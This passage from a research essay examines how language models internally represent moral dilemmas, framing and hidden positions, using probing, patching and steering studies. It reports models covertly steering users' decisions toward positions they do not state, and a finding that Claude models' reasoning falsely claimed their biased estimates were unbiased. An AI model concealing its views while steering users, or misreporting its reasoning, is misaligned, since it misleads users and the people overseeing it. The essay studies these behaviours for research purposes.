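This is good evidence that the smallest OLMo model encodes something about the moral character of an act in context. But the evidence concerns whether an act is good or bad, and the later study reports no similar control for its dilemma probes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated both the foundation sentences and the dilemmas, so similar word choices could explain some of the overlap between them.

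The claim that the models represent tension rather than a verdict rests mainly on how evenly the dilemma directions draw on the two foundations in conflict. The average dilemma direction drew almost equally on both within the plane of its two foundations, with a balance score of 0.486, where 0.5 is even. Reblitz-Richardson argues that if, for example, the models always put care ahead of authority, the direction should lean heavily towards care.

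A probe direction balanced between care and authority doesn't show that the model is undecided between them. A probe trained to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences picks up whatever the dilemmas have in common, and a text about a suffering patient and a hospital protocol contains both care and authority regardless of which should take priority. The model could also encode a firm verdict along a different direction, which this probe was not trained to find. The probe's direction is also an average over many dilemmas, so it could be balanced even if the model strongly favored care in half of them and authority in the rest.

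A better test would check whether a probe can distinguish sentences in which two moral foundations conflict from sentences in which they agree. For example, "The nurse broke protocol to relieve the patient's pain" and "The nurse followed protocol to relieve the patient's pain" both involve care and authority, but the two conflict only in the first. A probe could still succeed by learning the word "broke", so researchers would need to train it on some pairs of foundations and test it on others, with different wording. If a probe trained only on conflicts between care and authority could also detect conflicts between loyalty and fairness, that result would be hard to explain unless the model had some general representation of conflict.

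### Recognising a dilemma and being undecided

Even that result would leave open whether the model represents moral uncertainty. A reader of the aunt's story can see that her promise conflicts with her niece's interest in the truth and still be sure that the aunt should tell her. A reader can also be morally unsure when only one value is involved. If the aunt had only told her brother "I'll be careful what I say", a reader might doubt whether she had made a promise.

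To encode indecision, a model would need to represent something about how the considerations balance and its confidence in that balance. It could represent that the considerations conflict without representing either. This is particularly clear in the nurse example, where the nurse has already acted and the sentence gives the reason. A model that represented the sentence accurately would encode a hard choice that someone has made, which doesn't require encoding indecision.

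Reblitz-Richardson did not ask the models what anyone should do, so there are no choices, token probabilities for options or confidence ratings to compare with the activations. In the ETHICS study, Xu and colleagues measured conflict as the disagreement between two probes. This measure had serious problems, but they could check whether it was associated with less consistent answers. Without any answers, we can't tell whether the OLMo models would be split on these dilemmas, or whether what they encode would affect their choices.

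Researchers had met a similar problem two years earlier in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) broke down the model's activations into millions of features, directions that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. One feature responded to inner conflict. The texts that activated it most included people calling themselves "so torn" or describing a "terrible quandary". Nearby features concerned trade-offs, opposing principles and guilt, and Anthropic's plain-language account also lists relationship breakups and the phrase "catch-22".

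The team also intervened on this feature. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it normally claimed to have done so, which its architecture makes impossible. Setting the conflict feature to twice its highest observed value made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. A feature for openness and honesty had much the same effect. The conflict feature could therefore influence behaviour, but it changed Claude's candour, and the experiment didn't test whether Claude became less decided about anything. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and the same caution applies to knowing about dilemmas.

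### What an intervention on conflict would have to show

Steering has produced clearer results for the foundations themselves. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They left out liberty and built a direction for each of the other five foundations from the difference between a model's average activations on scenarios about that foundation and on comparison scenarios. They then added or subtracted the direction while the model answered a standard moral values questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5.

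Adding the direction for a moral foundation raised the model's score for that foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. This held in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The researchers chose the layer for each model by how well steering worked there, so these are best-case results. Still, the effects extended to a different questionnaire about personal values and to a question about political views, which makes it less likely that the directions only controlled answers to one set of items.

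This is much stronger evidence of use than the OLMo study provides. Reblitz-Richardson steered the 7.3-billion-parameter model with its foundation directions and found effects that fitted the directions' labels, but did not compare these effects with those of random directions. The study reports no steering with the dilemma directions.

However, the questionnaire results don't show whether steering made the models more or less uncertain. Yu and colleagues calculated each score as an average of the five ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. A model gets a score of 4 if it puts all its probability on 4, but also if it splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5. Steering could therefore make a model more uncertain without changing its score. An experiment on uncertainty would also need to report the spread of the ratings.

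On dilemmas, the main difficulty would be telling doubt apart from a push towards one side. Suppose a model favours telling in one family dilemma and silence in another, with logit gaps of 2 and −2. Researchers add a supposed conflict direction, which might simply subtract 2 from both gaps or might halve them:

| | Probability of "tell", first dilemma | Probability of "tell", second dilemma |
|---|---|---|
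| Before steering | 88% | 12% |
| Both gaps lowered by 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Both gaps halved | 73% | 27% |

The second dilemma shows that the direction just favours silence, although the smaller gap in the first dilemma, taken alone, looks like a large increase in doubt. A direction that increases doubt should move the answers towards 50/50 whichever act the model preferred and whichever option the prompt listed first, and subtracting it should make close choices more decisive.

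Halving the logit gaps between answers would still not be enough to show that the direction represents moral conflict, because doubling the temperature has exactly the same effect on the probabilities. Adding a random vector of the same size might also make the probabilities more even by disrupting the model's processing. Researchers would therefore need to compare the conflict direction with random ones and check that it did not change the model's answers to hard factual questions.

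Steering might also make a model write more about competing obligations without changing its choices. That would be good evidence that the model uses the direction to describe conflicts, and some evidence that the direction does not encode doubt about how to resolve them.

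## Moral framing that a base model encodes but does not use

The OLMo experiments found information about dilemmas in base models, but the researchers did not ask the models what was right. In the workshop paper *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to judge sympathetic, critical and neutral accounts of the same events. Both versions' activations encoded the framing, but only the tuned version's verdicts consistently depended on it.

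This study examines framing and doesn't measure moral uncertainty. It is relevant here because it tests whether information that a probe can read from the activations affects the model's answer, which is what Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion requires.

### Two versions of one model

Half of the 100 dilemmas come from *Attack on Titan*, a Japanese manga and animated series, and half from *Game of Thrones*. In one *Game of Thrones* dilemma, a servant called Hodor holds a door shut against an army of the dead so the people he serves can escape. The sympathetic version praises his devotion, and the critical version describes his masters using him as a tool and leaving him to die.

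The researchers compared the logits of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next token, where "Yes" means the actions were justified. The framing shift is the gap between these logits in the sympathetic version minus the gap in the critical version. They also trained linear probes on last-token activations to tell sympathetic from critical versions, and tested each probe on dilemmas that were not in its training data.

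| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Average framing shift, in logits | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |

Shifting the gap by 12, from −6 to 6, raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.2% to 99.8%, ignoring other tokens. The tuned model's average gap was about −12 for the critical versions, −8 for the neutral ones and 0 for the sympathetic ones. At a gap of −8, the entropy is only 0.004 bits. A benchmark that used only neutral versions could therefore record near-certain condemnation, even though the sympathetic versions removed that leaning on average.

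The base model's logit gaps may be smaller overall, but that doesn't explain why its average shift is so much smaller than the tuned model's. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found that tuned models, including Gemma models, used a wider range of probabilities than their base versions when answering yes-or-no questions about insurance contracts. Here, the published confidence intervals imply that the shifts on individual dilemmas had a standard deviation of about 0.6 in the base model and 14 in the tuned one. Even relative to that spread, the average shift is only about 0.06 in the base model, against 0.9 in the tuned one.

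The framings differ in content as well as tone. The sympathetic Hodor story invites a judgment of Hodor, while the critical one invites a judgment of the people who sacrificed him, so a model could consistently answer "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. The critical version adds that he didn't understand what they were asking and couldn't have refused. Some of the shift therefore probably reflects different facts, or even a different act. This would be a serious problem for a study of bias, but it matters less for testing whether information in the text affects the verdict.

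### Tracing the framing to the answer

A network can encode information without using it, even when its task is very simple. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models trained on nested brackets, where the most recently opened bracket must be closed first. Probes could read the nesting depth and two other features from the activations. Removing the depth information hardly affected performance, but blocking the model's attention to the last unclosed bracket ruined it. Conversely, in image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations that could change the count even though probes recovered little information about it from them.

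Konrad and colleagues therefore used several measurements besides the probes. The first was the cosine between two directions. The framing direction is the average activation for the sympathetic versions minus the average for the critical ones. The judgment direction is the one that most directly raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" at the end of the network. At layer 25 of 34, the cosine was 0.04 in the base model and 0.31 in the tuned one. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the base model's directions were close to unrelated.

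The second measurement was **activation patching**, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers ran the tuned model on both versions of a dilemma, copied the last token's activations at layer 20 from one run into the other, and let the remaining layers finish. They measured recovery as

$$R = \frac{\text{patched gap} - \text{original gap}}{\text{source gap} - \text{original gap}}$$

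where the source is the run that supplied the activations. Suppose the gap is −10 for the critical version and 2 for the sympathetic one. If copying the sympathetic activations into the critical run raises its gap from −10 to −4, then $R = 6/12 = 0.5$. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it reproduced the whole difference.

Copying critical activations into sympathetic runs gave a recovery of 0.89, while copying in the other direction gave 0.52. These figures cover only the 83 dilemmas whose gaps differed by at least 2, because dividing by a difference near zero would make the ratio meaningless. Konrad and colleagues suggest that the patches worked better towards condemnation because the tuned model already leaned that way. Recovery may also be incomplete because the patch does not change the earlier tokens, which still carry information about the original wording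 to later layers.

Patching at this point transfers everything the model has computed at the last token, including any verdict already forming. To isolate the framing, the researchers found the four directions along which the sympathetic and critical activations differed most, and removed whatever these shared with the judgment direction. Deleting the remaining directions from the activations at layer 20 reduced the framing shift by 82%. The most effective of 20 random sets of four directions reduced it by 23%. Some reduction was expected, because the researchers chose directions that captured the differences between framings. But the size of the effect suggests that information perpendicular to the judgment direction can still change the verdict.

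Last, the researchers looked for the parts of the network that carry the framing into the verdict. They ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much more each one pushed towards "Yes" in the sympathetic versions. They then replaced the outputs of the top ten with their averages over the whole dataset. This **ablation** keeps the heads' average contribution but removes any difference between framings. It reduced the framing shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04, while ablating ten random heads changed it by only 0.23 on average. Ten other heads had been reducing the shift, and ablating them raised it to 14.65.

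Together, these interventions are good evidence that the tuned model uses information about the framing. They also show that the cosine is a poor test of whether a model uses that information. The tuned model's cosine stayed below 0.05 through layer 22, although the interventions at layer 20 had large effects. Shi similarly found a direction that was almost perpendicular to the verdict direction and still changed verdicts. The base model's cosine of 0.04 therefore doesn't show that the model ignores framing.

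A direction that separates the framings well may still give little control over the answer. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier study from the same project, steered Gemma 3 4B along the average framing direction and recovered less than 5% of the difference in judgments.

### What "unused" means for a base model

Konrad and colleagues report patching and ablation only for the tuned model. Patching the base model in the same way would have been pointless, because hardly any of its gaps would have differed by the required 2 logits. Their claim that framing has no causal effect on the base model's judgment rests on the average shift of 0.04.

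That figure supports a narrow version of the claim. Rewriting the story is an intervention on the framing, so if it doesn't change the Yes–No gap on average, no internal representation of the framing can have a consistent net effect on that gap. On individual dilemmas, the gap typically did move by about 0.6, enough to turn a 50% chance of "Yes" into 65%, but in no consistent direction.

The broader claim, that the base model doesn't use framing in moral judgment, assumes that its judgment would show up in the choice between "Yes" and "No". But a base model might follow the story and the question with another question, a line from an exam paper or a reader's comment. If "Yes" and "No" are both unlikely, the gap between their probabilities may reflect little more than how common each word is in that position. The framing could still affect the rest of the continuation, since a base model that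 ignored the narrator's attitude would be bad at continuing the story.

Konrad and colleagues report neither the total probability the base model gave to "Yes" and "No" nor a check with an easy factual question, such as whether Hodor held the door. If the base model's gap shifted correctly on such questions but stayed flat on the moral ones, the flat response would be much more informative.

Other experiments show how much the prompt can matter. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma 2 9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, but at most 22% of its answers followed the required step-by-step format. Even tuned models can fail to respond to a particular wording. In the last phase of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained until the stated threshold reached 80%.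 The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction at a threshold of 100%, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80%.

Researchers can help a base model recognise the task. Purushothama and colleagues ended their prompts with "Final answer is:" after early trials showed that this encouraged an immediate verdict. A more direct method is to take a direction that represents the task from the tuned model's activations and add it to the base model's. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) used this method to bring three base models close to their tuned versions on the tasks tested. If this method also made the base Gemma model's verdicts depend on framing, the most likely explanation for the original result would be that the model hadn't treated the prompt as a question to answer.

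In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. They used patching to find attention heads that carry a user's mistaken opinion into the answer. After adapting the prompts for a base model, they found the same mechanism there, and post-training strengthened it from 0.051 to 0.116 on their measure. Moral framing may work the same way, in which case tuning would strengthen an existing connection between the framing and the verdict rather than create one.

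Research on other moral representations also suggests that tuning changes how models use information they already encode. Yu and colleagues found that base models already contain structure corresponding to moral foundations and that later training rearranges it. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open models, including a moral signal that affects their outputs. It traced most of the change in that signal to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, rather than to later training on preferences.

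Konrad and colleagues found the effect of framing in all ten tuned models they tested, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with average shifts between 3.6 and 17.8. However, these tests used the same fictional dilemmas, and the models may have learned fans' opinions of the characters during training. When the researchers replaced the names in 40 of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, the shift in Gemma 3 4B fell from 8.96 to 6.19. The evidence for a contrast between base and tuned models is weaker, because it comes from a single pair.

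### A version of the test for moral uncertainty

The same method could test whether a model uses a representation of moral doubt. Researchers would write three versions of each dilemma, similar in length and detail. In one version of the aunt's story, the daughter needs her family history for a diagnosis, which strongly favours telling. In another, the truth would put someone's life at risk, which strongly favours silence. In the third, the reasons are closely balanced. A probe for doubt should separate the balanced version from the other two, while a probe for the verdict would separate the two one-sided versions from each other.

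The point in the prompt where the researchers read the activations would matter, because just before the answer a probe might detect only that the logits of the two options are close. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reads them before the question that asks for a judgment, after it, and immediately before the verdict. It also varies the answer format between "Yes" and "No", "A" and "B", and a negated question. If the model represents doubt about the aunt's choice, a probe should be able to detect it before the prompt sets the answer format, and should still detect it when the format changes.

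Patching needs more care than it did for framing. Copying all the last token's activations from the balanced version into a one-sided version would also copy a nearly tied verdict, making the answer less decisive whether or not the model represented doubt. Researchers should transfer only the component that the probe identified, after removing its overlap with the direction that favours one answer over the other. They should also take it from a different dilemma, such as a balanced case about allocating medicine, to avoid transferring anything specific to telling or silence.

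In the recovery formula, the source gap would then be replaced by the gap in the aunt's own balanced version. Suppose this is 0, and the one-sided versions have gaps of 6 and −6, with positive numbers favouring telling. The table shows what patching might do if the transferred component encoded different things:

| What the component encodes | Gap when telling is favoured | Gap when silence is favoured | Hedging | Requests for missing facts |
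|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral doubt | 6 → 3 | −6 → −3 | Probably more | Little change if the facts are complete |
| Doubt of any kind | 6 → 3 | −6 → −3 | Probably more | More |
| A preference for silence | 6 → 3 | −6 → −9 | Little change | Little change |
| A cautious style | 6 → 6 | −6 → −6 | More | Perhaps more |

As with steering, the clearest sign of use would be less decisive answers in both one-sided versions, here with a recovery of 0.5 in each. Researchers should measure this in logits because, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. For example, reducing the logit gap from 6 to 3 lowers the probability of the favoured answer only from 99.8% to 95%, which a test based on ten sampled answers would probably miss.

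More hedging would be weaker evidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), strengthening 20 features associated with expressing uncertainty in Qwen3-4B made its answers about probable and improbable events sound less certain. Doing the same on a moral question could make the answer more tentative without changing how the model had weighed the reasons. Hedging would be stronger evidence if the same patch also made the model's choices less decisive. Lower stated confidence would need similar support, because Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to stand by an answer.

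Requests for information mainly help distinguish moral doubt from factual doubt. A model that is unsure of the facts should request more of them, whereas a morally unsure model has little to request if the story already gives every relevant fact, although it might still ask what the user values. Researchers could check whether the component is specific to moral doubt by repeating the patch with a source dilemma that is morally clear but omits an important fact.

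Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, ran a factual version of this part of the test. They used questions that lacked a detail such as a time or place. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" doesn't name the sport. Probes on three tuned models distinguished the ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91–97% accuracy, yet the models answered many of the ambiguous ones without asking what the user meant. On a set of questions that Llama 3.1 8B had always answered directly, changing three neurons made it ask for clarification or decline 52% of the time.

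The result shows that a tuned model can encode a reason to hesitate and still answer directly. But as in the abstention experiment on Gemma, the steering direction might encode the decision to hesitate rather than the reason for it, because the researchers built it partly from cases where the model had already declined or asked for clarification. They also counted refusals and requests for clarification together, and a moral version of the experiment would have to count them separately.

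Running the moral test on base and tuned versions of the same model, with prompts that both could follow, would show how tuning affects the model's use of doubt. Tuning might connect doubt to the answers, as it seems to have done with framing in Gemma. It might also weaken an existing connection, for instance if raters preferred decisive verdicts, and the tuned model would then encode doubt that its forced choices no longer reflected. Researchers should still examine the model's longer advice before calling that doubt unused, because information can affect one kind of reply and not another.

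## Positions that models hold but do not state in their advice

A model that tells a user "it depends on your values" may be unsure what is right, or it may favour one side without saying so. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made six current models take sides on contested questions, then checked whether the same positions showed up when a user asked for help deciding. On political questions, two models withheld a verdict about equally often, but when forced to choose, one usually took a strong position and the other rarely did.

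The researchers asked six models 220 questions. They rewrote 50 from MoralChoice's high-ambiguity dilemmas. Another 150 covered public policy, social conventions and software engineering, and the last 20 were about how far people should trust AI. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and three with public weights: Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B.

### Own influence and ask influence

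Each question came with two opposing one-sentence answers. In the forced choice, the researchers showed the model both answers and required it to choose one and explain why. They sampled six responses in separate conversations, varied which answer came first, and treated the side the model favoured as its position.

The study dropped a question for a model if the model's six choices split evenly. This rule removes answers that depend only on the order of the options, but it could also remove answers from a model that is torn between them. It had little effect, because only 13 of the 1,320 combinations of model and question split evenly. A model with a 50% chance of picking either side would split three to three about 31% of the time, so probably no more than about 40 combinations (3%) were 50/50 choices.

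The researchers then used three other kinds of prompt, each in a new conversation:

- **Advocacy** asks for the strongest good-faith argument for one of the two answers.
- **Hypothetical** comes from a user who has been asked the question, leans towards one answer and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice** comes from a user who has to make the decision, and who again leans one way.

Two other language models scored how strongly each response supported either side, from −4 to 4. Positive scores favour the side that the tested model chose when forced. Let $s_w$ be the score when the user leans the model's way (or asks for an argument for that side), and $s_a$ the score when the user leans the other way. Then

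$$m = \frac{s_w+s_a}{2} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{s_w-s_a}{2}$$

**Own influence**, $m$, is how far the responses favour the model's side regardless of the user's view. **Ask influence**, $d$, is how far the responses shift toward the user's view.

Suppose a model picks "tell her" in the aunt's dilemma. Its reply scores 3 when the user leans towards telling and −1 when the user leans towards silence. Own influence is then 1 and ask influence is 2, so the user's opinion affects the reply more than the model's does, but the model's opinion still shifts the reply towards telling.

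| Pattern | User leans the model's way | User leans the other way | $m$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always backs the user | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Always backs its own side | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Supports neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When asked to argue a side, all six models did so almost without reserve, with an average $d$ of 3.87 and an $m$ near zero, so their own positions don't prevent them from making the opposite case. But when a user wanted help with the same questions, every model followed the user less and its own position more. The models' own positions had the most influence on moral questions, more than four times as much as on public policy.

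A strong pull isn't necessarily a fault. In one of the moral questions, a corporate executive can secretly read a competitor's confidential information before making an investment. Claude Sonnet 5 opposed this whichever way the user leaned, and its replies scored 4 both times. Many people would say that this question has a correct answer, although Pradhan and colleagues describe their questions as having none. Like much of MoralChoice's hard set, the question seems to offer two options, only one of which breaks a moral rule.

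The replies seldom mentioned that the model had a position. When replies to hypothetical prompts criticised only the user's side, 85% of them presented no view as the model's own. The paper calls this covert steering, but "covert" fits some of these replies badly. Grok opened every reply about cancelling student debt with "No.", so a user who favoured cancellation could hardly have missed the disagreement. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of concealment. Claude models' values affected their answers on a task that required rough numerical estimates, but the models claimed in their written reasoning that the answers were unbiased.

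### Two models that gave no verdict

The results for the hypothetical prompts on public policy show how little hedging reveals by itself:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
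| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

When giving advice, Sonnet and Muse both usually reached no verdict, and neither changed its advice much depending on the user. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse stated no view of its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse generally conceals a strong position, while Sonnet withholds a weak one.

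This contrast comes entirely from the models' outputs. A behavioral test can distinguish the two models if it includes a forced choice as well as a measure of hedging, which isn't enough on its own. This is useful because outside researchers can't examine the activations of closed models such as Sonnet.

The gap between 4% and 73% makes the difference between Sonnet and Muse look larger than it is. Sonnet's forced choices had an average strength of 1.96 (moderate support on the scoring scale), and Muse's averaged 3.03 (strong support). If "strong" means a score of about 3 or more, a one-point difference in the averages could easily produce that gap.

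A weaker forced choice does not necessarily mean more doubt either. The scoring instructions were to ignore confidence, so a score of 2 means only that the text moderately supports one side. If the strength is an average of six signed scores, it also does not distinguish moderate responses from inconsistent ones, because six responses at 2 have the same average as five at 3 and one at −3.

Sonnet might also be confident in a position between the two extremes. A model that was certain governments should cancel some student debt, but not most of it, would give only moderate support to either extreme. The aunt could also take a middle course by suggesting a DNA test without explicitly breaking her promise. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 15 models could choose a compromise or a reframed alternative as well as the two original options. The extra options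 substantially changed the models' choices, and compromise was especially popular.

Training could also explain Sonnet's missing verdicts, since Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid giving users unsolicited political opinions. Although a forced-choice question does solicit an opinion, the same training could also soften the model's answer to it.

### Hedging that depends on who is named

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, treat hedging as a way of avoiding commitment rather than as an expression of uncertainty. For each of 205 national and ethnic groups, they asked seven models 23 questions about basic human rights, such as whether the group's members should have the right to own property or return to their country.

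A response counted as hedging if it raised an opposing view, unless it did so only to refute that view. Merely describing the practical or legal status of a right did not count. No model hedged about slavery or torture. Models sometimes endorsed other rights for one group but hedged about the same rights for another. In one published pair of responses, a model clearly affirmed one group's right of return but included a section of arguments against another group's.

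Hedging varied with the named group in four of the seven models, by a statistically significant amount. The evidence is strongest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups. Claude Sonnet 4 is also one of the four, but it hedged for only 2.4% of groups, or about five, and the researchers' chi-square test is unreliable with so few cases.

Someone who doubts that there is a right of return should doubt it for nearly every group. Facts about a group could justify small differences, for instance if its members' citizenship is in dispute, but political controversy seems to explain most of the difference better. Adding "Given their history" to the questions increased hedging in every model. Javed and colleagues suggest that hedging may be a side effect of training that rewards responses many different raters would consider harmless. A model trained this way would hedge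 where raters were likely to object, whether or not it encoded any doubt.

### Does a forced choice reveal a position or create one?

The claim that Muse conceals its positions assumes that it has them even when nobody forces it to choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that if a model takes sides only when forced to, the side it picks doesn't justify conclusions about its values.

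One study tested ten models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with no neutral option. Most of the models often declined to pick an answer unless the prompt required one. The study also tried ten slightly different wordings on two models, such as asking for the model's "thoughts" on a statement instead of its "view". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 statements, and a Mistral model to 14. These models are now very old, but Pradhan and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of prompt, so their forced-choice results could also depend on wording.

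Format can affect comparisons with people too. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that none of 11 models differed significantly from human judgments when they answered on a rating scale, but nine did in open-ended answers. (The human sample was only four people judging 20 scenarios.)

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing two values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. A forced choice would have turned all of these answers into preferences. Huang found much less indecision in frontier models' free-form decisions, so the rate probably depends on the models tested and on whether the prompt offers a neutral answer.

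The preferences that models stated when they could decline were more informative. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values twice, once from these abstract comparisons and once from forced choices in detailed dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the abstract comparisons were forced and about 0.7 when the model could decline them. This suggests that forcing a choice sometimes creates a preference instead of revealing one, and that letting a model decline helps to distinguish the two cases.

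In the advice experiment, 46% of replies to the hypothetical prompts criticised only the user's position when the user leaned against the side the model had chosen, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. The models' choices therefore predicted what they wrote in separate conversations, which would not have happened if they had been inventing positions on the spot.

But this evidence is missing for the study's best example of a concealed position, Muse's position on public policy. Muse's own influence there was 0.04 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.23), so the position had no detectable effect on the advice. Perfect concealment would produce this result, but so would a forced choice that created the position.

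Indirect questions might reveal these positions. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) borrows a method that social scientists use when people may not answer honestly. The model sees a list of statements and reports only how many it agrees with. Some lists include an extra, sensitive statement, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified." If the average count rises from 2 to 2.6 when that statement is on the list, the model accepted it about 60% of the time.

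Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected all four sensitive statements when asked about them directly, but the number of statements it agreed with rose when any of the four was added to a list. Adding an obviously false statement didn't change the count, so the longer list wasn't the cause. If Muse's counts on policy statements matched its forced choices, we would have better reason to think it already held those positions.

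Even a position that a model holds in one conversation may not last through another. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had simulated users talk with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese over five turns. The median rate of siding with whatever the user believed was 50% when users repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion and 79% when they argued for their own. Most models that seemed opinionated under direct questioning mirrored the user when the user argued.

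The prompt's language may also matter, and Pradhan and colleagues used only English. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured what models treated as the neutral point on political topics in open-ended text. Effects involving the prompt's language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, compared with 12% for effects involving the choice of model.

### Probing for agreement

Researchers can check the forced-choice results by using a probe to look for a position when the prompt doesn't force a choice. For the three open models, Pradhan and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether the answer it favoured matched the model's forced choice. They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the model's activations before it had written its reply, and tested the probes on other questions. Since the researchers know which answer each prompt favours, they can infer which side the model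 chose from whether the probe detects agreement or disagreement.

On public policy, Ministral followed the user's lean closely, but the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. On the moral questions, with about 100 prompts of each kind, the probes performed well above chance in all three models. A probe trained on one kind of prompt also worked on the other two. Probes trained on four subject areas worked on the fifth, although the best direction differed between areas. These results partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement.

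The result makes it less likely that the forced choices created the positions, but the probes may have detected only whether the user's view is conventional. A model's choices probably often match the conventional answer, such as refusing to read a competitor's secrets, and the imitating model would also encode whether a view is conventional. The probes' success across subjects doesn't rule this out, because code reviews and student debt also have conventional answers. A better test would use questions on which the three models chose different sides. If each model's probe followed that model's own choice, convention couldn't explain the result.

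*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered political prompts with balanced summaries, even though a direction in its activations separated Republican from Democratic politicians' tweets with an AUC of 0.935. Tam interprets this as partisan structure that training has disconnected from the output, much as the base Gemma model encoded moral framing without using it. But the direction could reflect how each party writes rather than a position the model holds. The labels in Pradhan and colleagues' study are better suited to finding a position because they come from the model's own choices.

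These labels don't record how sure the model is. If a model always chooses the likelier answer, its prompts get the same labels whether its credence in that answer is 0.6 or 0.99, so a probe trained on them isn't trained to separate a slight leaning from near-certainty. The 88% accuracy measures how often the probe correctly identified Ministral's side, not how confident Ministral was.

The probes also worked worst on Muse. In one application, the researchers used them to detect conversations in which the model disagreed with the user. Ministral's probe detected 77% of these and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. Muse's detected 51% and wrongly flagged 34%, even though the figures come from data used to fit the probe. So the internal evidence is weakest for the model whose hedging most clearly seemed to conceal a position, and there is none for Sonnet, whose weights are not public.

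### Steering the advice

To test whether the agreement signal affects advice, the researchers built a direction from the difference between a model's average activations when it agreed with the stated answer and when it disagreed. They then pushed the activations against the model's position, towards disagreement if the user shared that position and towards agreement if the user opposed it. The full push was three times the difference between the two averages.

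On the hypothetical prompts, steering moved Qwen's average score from 1.29 to −1.76, so its replies favoured the side it had rejected. Ministral's replies also reversed, though about half were garbled at full strength. Steering at half strength left 96% usable and moved them the same way. On the moral questions, the researchers also tried steering only the conversations in which the user opposed the model's position. Qwen's and Ministral's replies then followed the user more, while Muse's barely changed. Steering of the same strength in random directions had little effect, so the result depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

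Deleting the direction, however, left the replies unchanged. This may be partly because deletion is a much smaller intervention. It removes the natural gap between agreeing and disagreeing conversations, while the full push moves each group by three times that gap in opposite directions, changing the difference between them by six gaps. If the effects were proportional, deletion would have had a sixth of the push's effect and lowered Qwen's score from 1.29 to about 0.8. This rough estimate suggests that the smaller size of the intervention doesn't fully explain why the replies stayed the same.

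Pradhan and colleagues think the signal is redundant, meaning that other directions carry the same information. Deleting one direction would then leave the advice unchanged, while steering along it could still change the advice. Steering therefore shows that the direction can control the advice, but not that the advice normally depends on it. The tuned Gemma study found stronger evidence that the model uses its framing directions, because deleting them removed most of the effect.

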